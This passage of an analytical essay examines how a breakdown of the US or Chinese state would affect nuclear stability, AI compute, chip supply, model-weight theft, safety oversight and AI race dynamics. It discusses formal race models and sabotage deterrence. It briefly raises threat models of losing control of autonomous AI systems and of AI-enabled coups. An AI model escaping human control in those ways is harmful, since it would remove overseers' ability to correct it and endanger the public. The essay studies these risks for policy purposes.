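Finding most of the weapons would not be enough. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five launchers would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives. Missing a submarine would be worse than missing a launcher, since a single American submarine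 typically carries around 90 warheads.

Fearon's model gives a more general test. Let *p_f* be a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and *p_s* its chance if the other side does. No peaceful settlement is stable if *p_f* − *p_s* is greater than *c_A* + *c_B*, the two sides' costs of war measured as shares of the value of what they are fighting over. The difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so if the combined costs exceed that value, some stable settlement exists, however large the advantage of striking first. A few surviving warheads would be enough to make the costs that high.

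AI-aided tracking would therefore make a strike tempting only if it convinced the attacker that there would be almost no retaliation. A breakdown could add to that confidence, because the attacker might expect surviving crews to receive no valid launch order. But it would be hard to check whether those crews would hold their fire. Some might have authority to launch without the leadership, and others might act on their own after seeing their country attacked.

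The model also leaves out a defensive motive. A rival that believed a reckless faction was about to launch might strike first to limit the damage to itself, even if it expected to gain nothing. Better tracking would make such a strike seem more feasible, and a false identification could make it seem urgent.

The claim that AI would make a broken state more tempting to attack is plausible but incomplete, and it applies more to China than to the United States. To disarm the United States, a rival would still have to find every American submarine at sea. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, and a rival that knew the sites could target them without AI, though AI could help it track China's mobile missiles and submarines.

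## What would happen to AI companies, chips and model weights

A breakdown would also disrupt the AI industry, affecting compute, model weights, people and money in different ways. The evidence is indirect and comes from where these things are today and how companies and governments have behaved in much smaller disputes.

### Where the computers are

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The table shows how the shares would change if some of this capacity stopped working and the rest kept running.

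| Capacity out of action | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Half of the American capacity | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| All of the American capacity | 0% | 36% | 64% |
| Half of the Chinese capacity | 76% | 5% | 19% |
| All of the Chinese capacity | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The United States could lose half its compute and still have more than three times as much as China. It would have to lose about 86 per cent to fall to China's level. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), compute is the real American advantage, more than a shrinking lead on benchmarks. If that is right, a short coup that left the data centres running would do little direct damage to the American lead.

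These figures apply only if somebody can use all the compute in the country, which might not be possible if the country split. The largest sites are far apart. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest is a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic share, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second, with 946, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is third, with 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a conflict along regional lines could leave a developer's staff under one government and its main computers under another.

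A regional government or a few saboteurs could also shut down a data centre of this size without entering it, by cutting off its electricity or cooling. The damage might be temporary, since developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one.

The giant sites matter most for training the largest models, but they hold a minority of the world's AI chips. The sites covered by Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* held about 26 per cent of world capacity in March 2026. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers. A developer or government that lost the Abilene site could therefore take over chips that now do other work. Training on scattered chips is slower and harder, so these chips would replace only part of the loss.

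Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In a crisis, a cloud company might cut off a developer that could not pay. But the cloud companies also have data centres in Europe and Asia, where a developer might be able to continue its work. The host government would then gain some power over the developer.

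China's data centres are smaller. Epoch estimates that a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China has encouraged companies to build data centres in its north and west, where power is cheap, but most of its leading developers are in Beijing and the eastern cities. The break-up of China could therefore separate researchers from the computers they use, too.

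### The supply of new chips

Chips already in place quickly become less important. Stanford HAI finds that world AI capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the United States received no new chips and China's capacity grew at that rate, China would catch up in about 20 months.

China probably could not grow that fast on its own chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute in 2026 as Nvidia, the leading American designer. But enforcement of American export controls might lapse in a breakdown, and Nvidia's Taiwanese suppliers would look for new customers. Even with the controls in force, smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

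The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Its factories in Taiwan could keep running through an American breakdown, but they produce chips that American companies design and pay for. Nvidia, in turn, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan for its newest platform, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

TSMC's factories in Arizona could not yet replace those in Taiwan. SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting, cites estimates by the industry analyst Handel Jones that Arizona produces about 30,000 wafers a month, the discs from which chips are cut, while Taiwan produces 250,000 to 300,000 advanced ones. The Arizona process is about two generations older than Taiwan's, and the chips still go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins them into finished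 processors. An American faction that captured the Phoenix site therefore could not finish an AI processor without foreign help.

This may change. On 4 December TSMC added $100 billion to the $265 billion it had already committed to the United States, and it plans 12 factories near Phoenix. At least two will make packaging components (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). But Taiwanese rules require overseas factories to stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan, and a breakdown would probably stop construction.

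The worst case for chip supply is an American breakdown that leads to a war over Taiwan. Lawfare points out that export controls, by cutting China off from the best Taiwanese chips, have weakened the "silicon shield", the idea that China will not attack because it needs Taiwan's chips. *The U.S.-China AI Race* adds that Chinese regulators are considering banning the use of foreign factories for advanced chips. Capturing TSMC would not necessarily help China. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that much of the industry would be destroyed and its engineers would be unlikely to cooperate, so the war would mainly cut everyone off from Taiwanese production. China's own factories would suffer less, so the American lead would shrink, and the world would have far fewer new chips.

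A Chinese breakdown would hurt China's chip supply more than America's. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Huawei also needs foreign memory chips, without which its output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. American manufacturers would also be affected, because a factory can stop for lack of a single material. More than 5 per cent of their equipment and materials come from China, which also has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*.

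### Model weights compared with warheads

Insiders or armed factions might steal model weights in a breakdown, as they might steal warheads, though the two kinds of theft differ in several ways.

| | Nuclear warhead | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a theft | The owner no longer has the warhead, so a count can reveal the loss. | The owner still has the original, so a count reveals nothing. |
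| Locks | A permissive action link can prevent anyone from arming it without a code. | Encryption protects a stored file, but anyone with an unencrypted copy can run it. |
| What a thief needs | Codes or a skilled technician, and a way to deliver the weapon. | Advanced chips, electricity and some engineers. |
| Useful life | Decades, with maintenance. | Months at the frontier, though longer for many tasks. |
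| Recovery | Possible if someone finds it. | Nearly impossible, because the thief may have made more copies. |

Computer logs may record the copying of a very large file, but someone has to monitor them, and in a breakdown the security staff might have fled or be helping the thief. A government that recaptured a laboratory would find the model weights still there and might never learn who else had a copy. The Soviet Union's successors could at least check for missing warheads by comparing serial numbers with the records in Moscow.

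The need for compute gives only limited protection against the use of stolen weights. The six-terabyte model described earlier would fit in the memory of a little over 30 chips with 190 gigabytes each, roughly what recent Nvidia chips have. Many governments and companies could obtain that many chips. A thief could then run a frontier model, but would need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to serve millions of users or train a successor.

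More reassuringly, model weights go out of date quickly. If the American lead is about eight months, a Chinese company that stole the best released American model would jump ahead by about that much. Anyone else who stole it would have a model that competitors could match within a year, if development continued elsewhere. Unreleased models could be worth more, and so could a company's training methods, which would also help the thief build later models.

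Openly released models reduce the value of theft further. Several Chinese developers, including Moonshot with Kimi K3, let anyone download their models' weights. Someone content with a model some months behind the frontier has no reason to steal one. Theft matters most for abilities where open models are still well behind, such as cyber tasks.

Chinese models whose weights have already been published would survive a breakdown in China even if their developers closed, because copies are on computers around the world and nobody could recall them. But no new models would follow, and companies that had come to rely on free Chinese models would have to pay for American ones or fall behind.

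In a breakdown, the loss of model weights seems much more likely than the loss of a warhead and, for now, much less dangerous. The danger depends on what the models can do. If a future model could give a small group most of what it needed for a biological weapon or a devastating cyberattack, a few months of exclusive use would be long enough to cause a catastrophe, even if the weights lost their value after that.

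### Researchers and investors

American AI depends heavily on immigrants. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to where someone was born, and staff at the leading companies may differ from researchers who publish at conferences, but the foreign share is clearly large.

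Foreign researchers would have reason to leave, because their right to work depends on visas that a paralysed federal government might not renew, and many have family elsewhere. American AI companies already have research offices in Britain, Canada, France and Switzerland, so they could move whole teams abroad without anyone changing employer. Unlike the Soviet weapons scientists of the 1990s, these researchers could find legal, well-paid work almost anywhere.

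Compute would limit what researchers could do after leaving the United States. Countries other than the United States and China together have about 18 per cent of the world's compute. A few hundred researchers arriving in London would need their old code and models, as well as a share of that capacity, which others already use. China would have more compute than any other country. Some Chinese-born researchers would probably return there, though a Chinese company might be slow to trust people who had spent years at an American competitor.

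If China broke down instead, Chinese researchers might have trouble moving to the United States, because companies and security agencies there would worry about spies. Singapore would be a natural alternative. A breakdown in either country would split up teams as well as relocate them, which matters because much of a laboratory's skill lies in people who have trained several large models together.

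Investment would probably stop before people left. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made $413 billion in capital investments in 2025, up 84 per cent in a year, and were on course for more than $600 billion in 2026. A data centre takes years to earn a return, so investing in one makes sense only if courts will enforce contracts, the currency will hold its value and nobody will seize the building. A disputed presidency would put all three in doubt, but the chips already installed would keep working.

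The harm from a halt in construction would start small and grow large. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If building stopped for a year, the largest site would be about 30% of the size the trend implies, since 1/2^(12/7) ≈ 0.30.

The war in Iran is a mild example of the same pattern. In April, Epoch judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the expansion of AI computing, but could slow data centre construction and interrupt investment from the Gulf states. That war was far from the main AI companies, whereas a conflict inside the United States would affect their premises, lenders and biggest customers at the same time.

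Chinese developers would run short of money sooner than American ones. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They rely more on other businesses and on the state, which would have more urgent uses for its money if it were fighting for survival.

### Who could give a laboratory orders

Nuclear forces have an official chain of command, even if two people claim to be at the top of it, but no such chain links an American AI company to the government. The company's managers answer to a board, and they obey the government because courts and police can enforce the law. If the federal government, a state governor and a rival claimant to the presidency gave them three different instructions, they would have no normal procedure for deciding which to follow.

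A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department gives some idea of how a government can pressure an AI company in peacetime. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, gives the dates. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th. He declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

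Two courts then reached different conclusions about much the same conduct by Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had no real evidence of a threat and was punishing the company. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, quotes the phrase "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

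In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse expects the court to agree because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The case is encouraging in one respect, which is that when a company refused a demand from the defence secretary, the government refused to buy from it rather than sending troops to its offices. But both sides were willing to wait for the courts, which were slow. The 180 days would have run out in early September, about three weeks before the appeals court ruled. In a breakdown, a claimant who wanted a model for intelligence or cyber operations would not wait seven months, and two claimants might each have a court on their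 side.

Physical control would then matter more than legal authority, and it would probably be divided. To run a developer's best model, a claimant would need the weights, the passwords, a working data centre and willing engineers. A governor who held the data centre could stop the model running but might be unable to restart it. Several people would therefore have a veto, which would help protect against a small group attempting an AI-enabled coup. This protection is limited, because a claimant who obtained one copy of the weights and a few dozen chips could run the model without the others' help.

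Engineers could refuse to help, as soldiers can. Unlike soldiers, they take no oath, are not bound by military law and are not trained to judge whose orders are valid, so a company's response might depend on a few executives. Many companies would probably try to stay neutral by shutting down outside access, but that would be difficult if hospitals, banks and both armies were already using the models.

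Chinese companies are more used to taking direct orders from the state, so a disputed succession would probably cause fewer open refusals, but it could cause more confusion. Regulators, provincial governments and the armed forces can all put pressure on a company, and each might follow a different leader. A developer in Hangzhou would have strong reasons to obey whoever controlled the city.

### Which safety work would stop

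Safety work depends on small, new and often voluntary institutions. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would stop testing models if its staff went unpaid or its parent department stopped functioning. Its British counterpart would survive an American breakdown, but it can test American models before release only if the companies cooperate.

Independent evaluators would be in a similar position. METR, a non-profit in California, and Apollo Research in London test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, which requires developers to give them access. Some of the funding for safety research outside the companies is also at risk. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its largest funders, made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, so a collapse in American technology shares would reduce what he could give.

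Voluntary commitments would be the easiest to abandon. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks setting out when a model would be too dangerous to release. Companies keep such promises partly because they fear bad publicity, lawsuits and new laws, but these would matter less to a company facing bankruptcy or demands from an armed faction. Laws might last longer. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state could keep enforcing it without the federal government. The European Union's AI Act would still apply to models sold in Europe.

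The dispute over Claude shows how caution could disappear more directly. Anthropic's two restrictions were safety limits it had set itself, and the defence secretary treated them as a danger to military operations even though the government was secure. A faction fighting to survive would be less patient and might regard any delay for testing as sabotage.

One could reasonably argue that slower AI development would matter more than all this. If advanced AI is dangerous, a country without new data centres, investors or foreign researchers would produce dangerous systems later, and perhaps the rest of the world could use the time to learn how to make them safe. Developers that had stopped training models would also not need evaluators. On this view, losing its AI industry would be terrible for the country but might reduce the risk to everyone else.

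A delay in AI development lowers the risk of disaster only if people use the extra time to make the later steps safer. Suppose that reaching a certain level of AI takes ten more major steps, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster if developers are careful and 3 per cent if they are not. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent, if they are careful, and 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 per cent, if they are not. Taking four times as long over the careless steps would leave the risk at 26 per cent. A breakdown would scatter or bankrupt many of the people who would work on making the steps safer.

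The order of events also favours the pessimistic view. A company can drop a safety test in a day and an agency can close in a week, but existing data centres could run for months or years, and cancelled construction would take effect only gradually. For a time, American developers would therefore have nearly all their present capability and much less supervision. A long civil war would change this, because power cuts, chip shortages and staff departures would eventually slow development far more than looser standards could speed it up.

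A brief or partial breakdown of the United States seems to make American AI development more dangerous than a complete one would. A three-month dispute over the presidency might leave developers with most of their compute and give each claimant a motive to use the developers' best models without restrictions. The same sequence is likely in China, but its developers are some months behind and have far fewer chips, so careless work there would be less likely to produce the most dangerous system first. Neither conclusion accounts for foreign competitors, who might see the leader's trouble as a reason to slow down or as an opportunity.

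## Whether rival AI developers would speed up or slow down

A developer whose strongest competitor is in trouble might spend more time on safety because no rival is close behind, or it might rush because it now has a chance to take the lead. The evidence consists of a few mathematical models, some strategic arguments and the history of earlier weapons races.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

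*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

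Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is Δ ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it by going just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile if

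*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*. A higher level would tempt the second team to overtake it. A lower level would only make a disaster more likely, because the leader would win anyway.

The teams could reach this point in small steps. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, if the leader took every precaution, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.8, which is much better for it than the 0.2 it would get from the leader's success. The leader would then cut its precautions slightly, the second team would cut further, and so on until the leader's safety level was 0.25 and the second team's was 0.05. Both would have done better if the leader had won with full precautions.

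The table applies the formula to several kinds of breakdown, with enmity fixed at 0.8. The gaps are invented and have no real-world units.

| Situation | Gap between the top two | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakdown | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| The leader slows down but stays ahead | 0.1 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| The leader drops out and the next two are close | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
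| The leader drops out and the next two are far apart | 0.7 | 0.875 | 12.5% |
| The second team drops out and the third is far behind | 0.9 | 1 | 0% |

Losing the leader can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the gap between the remaining teams. The race can be more dangerous if the leader loses ground but stays in than if it drops out. Losing the second team never increases the danger in this model, because the third team is at least as far behind the leader as the second was.

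The teams in the race are mostly companies, and several American companies are close to the frontier, so the second team is probably American, like the first. In that case, a Chinese breakdown would leave the gap between them unchanged. An American breakdown would disrupt several of the leading teams at once. The new gap might then be between two Chinese developers, or between a Chinese developer and whichever American company had kept its data centres running. Counting each country as one team would instead suggest that a Chinese breakdown would make the race safer, and that an American one could make it safer or more dangerous.

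A breakdown could also change enmity (*e*). With a gap of 0.2, lowering *e* from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the chance of disaster from 75 to 50 per cent. Chinese developers might fear a weak and divided United States less than a strong one, or might fear it more if a hostile faction seemed likely to take over its laboratories.

### Hidden capabilities, more teams and luck

During a breakdown, outsiders might not know which laboratories were still working. Armstrong and colleagues also consider a race in which each team knows only its own capability. With *n* teams, a team of capability *c* then chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. More capable teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway.

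For example, suppose there are three teams, enmity is 0.8 and the strongest team has a capability of 1.3. It chooses a safety level of 1.3/2.6, or 0.5. If it drops out and the next team has a capability of 0.7, that team faces one competitor instead of two and raises its safety level from about 0.27 to 0.39. The chance of disaster still rises from 50 to 61 per cent because, although the remaining teams are more careful than before, the new winner is less careful than the old one would have been.

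More teams usually mean more danger when capabilities are public, because the top two are more likely to be close in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 and enmity is 0.8, the average chance of disaster is 75 per cent with two teams and 87.5 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers. A breakdown could instead create more teams by splitting a company between two governments or scattering its researchers among new companies.

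The highest score always wins in this model, but real research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a measure of "decisiveness", meaning how reliably better performance leads to victory. The danger generally grows with decisiveness, since teams gain little by cutting corners if the result is mostly luck. Secrecy is safer in a very decisive race, because teams that can see they are close will sacrifice almost any precaution to get ahead. Openness is safer when the race is less decisive, because it shows weak teams that they have little to gain from taking risks. In one of the paper's simulations, secrecy becomes safer than openness once a team with a 0.2 advantage in score wins more than about 77 per cent of the time.

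It is unclear which side of that point AI is on. If more computing power reliably produces better models, the race is fairly decisive, and the confusion caused by a breakdown might slightly reduce the danger. If progress depends on unpredictable ideas, that confusion would increase the danger.

The missile race of the 1950s shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can be harmful. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. When Washington discovered its mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A government might make a similar mistake if it could no longer see inside a rival's AI laboratories because a faction had taken them over.

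### Laggards that take risks

In the original model only the winner can cause a disaster, so a team that has fallen behind is harmless. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests contribute to the danger too. Both teams then become less careful, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This version fits a breakdown better because a laboratory in a collapsing country might have no chance of winning and still lose control of a dangerous model.

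*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, looks more closely at laggards. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period they can deploy it or wait until they understand it better. A laggard with weak technology waits, because it would probably lose even if it cut corners. A more capable laggard that faces a bitter enemy is dangerous, because it could win, but only by deploying too early. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it becomes more cautious.

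A simplified, one-round version of the model shows how strongly a laggard can be tempted to deploy. As in the original, winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is the level of enmity, and a disaster is worth −1. This version assumes that the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d* and otherwise loses. Deploying is better if *e*(*w* + *d*) > *d*. With an enmity of 0.8, a laggard would accept a 10 per cent chance of disaster if its chance of winning were more than 2.5 per cent. With an enmity of 0.3, its chance of winning would have to be more than about 23 per cent.

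This complicates Armstrong's result that close races are the most dangerous. A country that had just lost first place would still have many of its chips, models and engineers, so it would be unusually capable for a country that was behind. If it blamed a foreign rival for its troubles, it would also be hostile to that rival.

### What the models leave out

These models are mainly useful for showing the direction of the effect a change might have, and none of them is a forecast. They have no units that anyone could measure in a real laboratory, and nobody has tested whether AI companies adjust their precautions to the size of their lead.

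They also assume that each competitor is a single decision-maker with stable aims. That is reasonable for a company in normal times, but not in the country that breaks down, where a governor, a general and a board of directors might all be giving instructions. They further assume that capabilities either stay fixed or grow steadily, so no one steals a model's weights or captures a data centre, and that war does not occur.

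In Armstrong's model, precautions reduce a developer's speed by exactly as much as they add in safety. In practice, some safety work slows development very little, and some makes a product more useful to customers. Companies also compete for revenue and investment, which do not depend only on who finishes first. If these motives matter most, the collapse of a foreign competitor would change companies' behaviour much less than the table suggests.

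### What a sole leader would do

A lead in AI is useful for safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead to make AI safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that it would do so in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They point out that the Trump administration has said it intends to dominate AI globally but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would do what its makers intend.

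Racing to develop AI carries the risks of being overtaken by a rival, starting a war and losing control of the AI. If China broke down, American developers would have less reason to worry about being overtaken, but they could still lose control of their own systems even without a rival. Slowing down would help reduce that risk. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that if development runs at twice the speed, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work. A sole leader that halved its speed would double that time. Supporters of racing reply that safety research depends on having more capable models to study, which would reduce the benefit of slowing down.

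The leader might instead try to use its advantage before the other country recovers, because a weakened rival can't credibly promise not to compete later (the commitment problem again). The temptation depends on whether AI can give one state a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to dominate all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think gaining such an advantage would probably take a very large lead, which is difficult to get because competitors can copy or steal models. They put AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means protection against the best-resourced states.

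These doubts are weaker if a rival state breaks down. If a country eight months behind stopped work for two years, the gap would grow to 32 months even if the leader made no sudden breakthrough. The rival's intelligence services might also be too disorganised to steal the leader's models. A rival's collapse is therefore one of the few events that could produce the kind of lead that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider unlikely.

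History gives little reason to expect the leader in a race to slow down quickly. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Franklin Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, partly because Japan was still fighting, and tested its first device that July. The United States also kept expanding its missile programme after learning in 1961 how far ahead it was, and had produced more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965.

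The missile case fits the theory of Emery-Xu and colleagues only up to 1961. Under the theory, a large and visible lead should have made the United States less competitive after that. Building more of a proven missile is different from inventing one, and the Soviet Union was still a functioning rival. But both cases suggest that a large programme can outlast the fear that started it. The main evidence against this is the slowdown in military competition after the Soviet collapse.

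AI companies would also have commercial reasons to continue. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, and cite research that traces that idea mainly to American sources, including the technology industry. If they are right, a Chinese collapse would deprive American companies of an argument against regulation, but those companies would still compete with each other. Chinese developers might continue at about the same speed after an American breakdown, unless their government saw an opportunity and gave them far more money and chips.

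### Whether a faltering state would gamble on AI

A government that is losing control at home may take risks that a secure one would not. Leaders who expect prison or death when they fall from power have less to lose from a disaster. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, governments that care less about a disaster choose lower levels of safety and their competitors respond by lowering theirs, so a desperate government could lead a stable one to take more risks too.

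AI would be an attractive gamble for leaders who can't rely on their soldiers, officials or police, because it might do some of the same work. They could use it to search intercepted messages, attack opponents' computer networks or run public services without the usual staff. For these purposes, their AI would only have to be better than their opponents', even if it lagged behind other countries' systems.

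A government in trouble seems more likely to use its companies' existing models, including unreleased ones, than to rush to build a much more powerful one. It would plausibly remove the restrictions on these models and deploy them before anyone had finished testing them, which could take only a few days if the companies cooperated. Training a new frontier model takes months, which the government might not have.

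The danger, like that from looser safety standards, would be greatest early in a breakdown, while the data centres still worked. Losing control of a model that could operate without human help might be irreversible.

### Agreements to hold back

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to superintelligence using its supporters' own assumptions. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would then have reason to attack a project before it finished. They add that the builder might lose control of a system stronger than any army. Even if the builder kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy.

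They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the chance that the other side holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers, even a poor system for checking compliance would give each side enough confidence to hold back.

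A breakdown could push trust below that low threshold. Suppose the country splits between two governments, each with its own data centres and each 30 per cent likely to hold back. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both hold back is 9 per cent, so the outside country should race. Rendall and colleagues describe a related danger, in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. Splitting one project into several makes it more likely that at least one will be reckless.

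The result also depends heavily on the payoffs. At one stage, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each side 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 3 and its competitor 0. With these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the other side will race, although they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. They put little weight on the exact figures, and their stronger argument is that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. That influence would be weak if the rival had no government able to change its developers' behaviour.

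Katzke and Futerman think governments could verify an agreement partly by watching for the very large data centres that superintelligence would probably require. Satellites could still do this during a breakdown, without anyone's permission. But a picture of a working data centre would not show which faction controlled it, or whether it was training a new model or running hospital software.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a more modest agreement, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, this pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is in a middle range. A breakdown could make the gap too small or too large. It would also leave the leader unsure whether the government receiving its discoveries would survive long enough to honour the pact.

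The surviving leader could share safety methods without asking for anything in return, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of an AI system. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the United States giving the Soviet Union information about permissive action links during the Cold War. But Stafford and colleagues show that partial safety improvements can make a government willing to deploy a technology it had considered too dangerous. In one of their low-enmity examples, a laggard holds back its most powerful technology if the chance of it causing a disaster is 17 to 20 per cent, but deploys it if the chance is below 17 per cent. Sharing would be safer with a desperate faction that was going to deploy its models anyway, because the methods could only reduce the danger.

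### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

Some strategists would rely on threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to use superintelligence to dominate the world would sabotage the project. It might start by secretly disrupting model training, then launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes energy infrastructure among the possible targets. If every government expected such a response, none would try to race ahead.

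Serious objections apply even when all the governments are stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that sabotage would probably only delay progress, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. If laboratories became hard to hack, only physical attacks would be left. Rendall and colleagues find it difficult to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless, though they think either might if it saw the other's AI improving itself very quickly.

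This kind of deterrence also needs a government that can understand a threat and act on it. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which presents the same proposal, calls for steps of escalation to be clearly communicated. If two people claimed the American presidency, China would not know which of them to warn. The one who received the warning might have no power over the laboratory in question, or might suspect that China was helping the other claimant. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of the proposal by stressing the need for stabilising measures, but these are hard to maintain without a single government on each side.

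China might then skip the warnings and sabotage the project in secret. Each American faction could easily blame the other for the damage. An attack on a data centre would be more dangerous, because officers already worried about a foreign strike might see it as the start of one.

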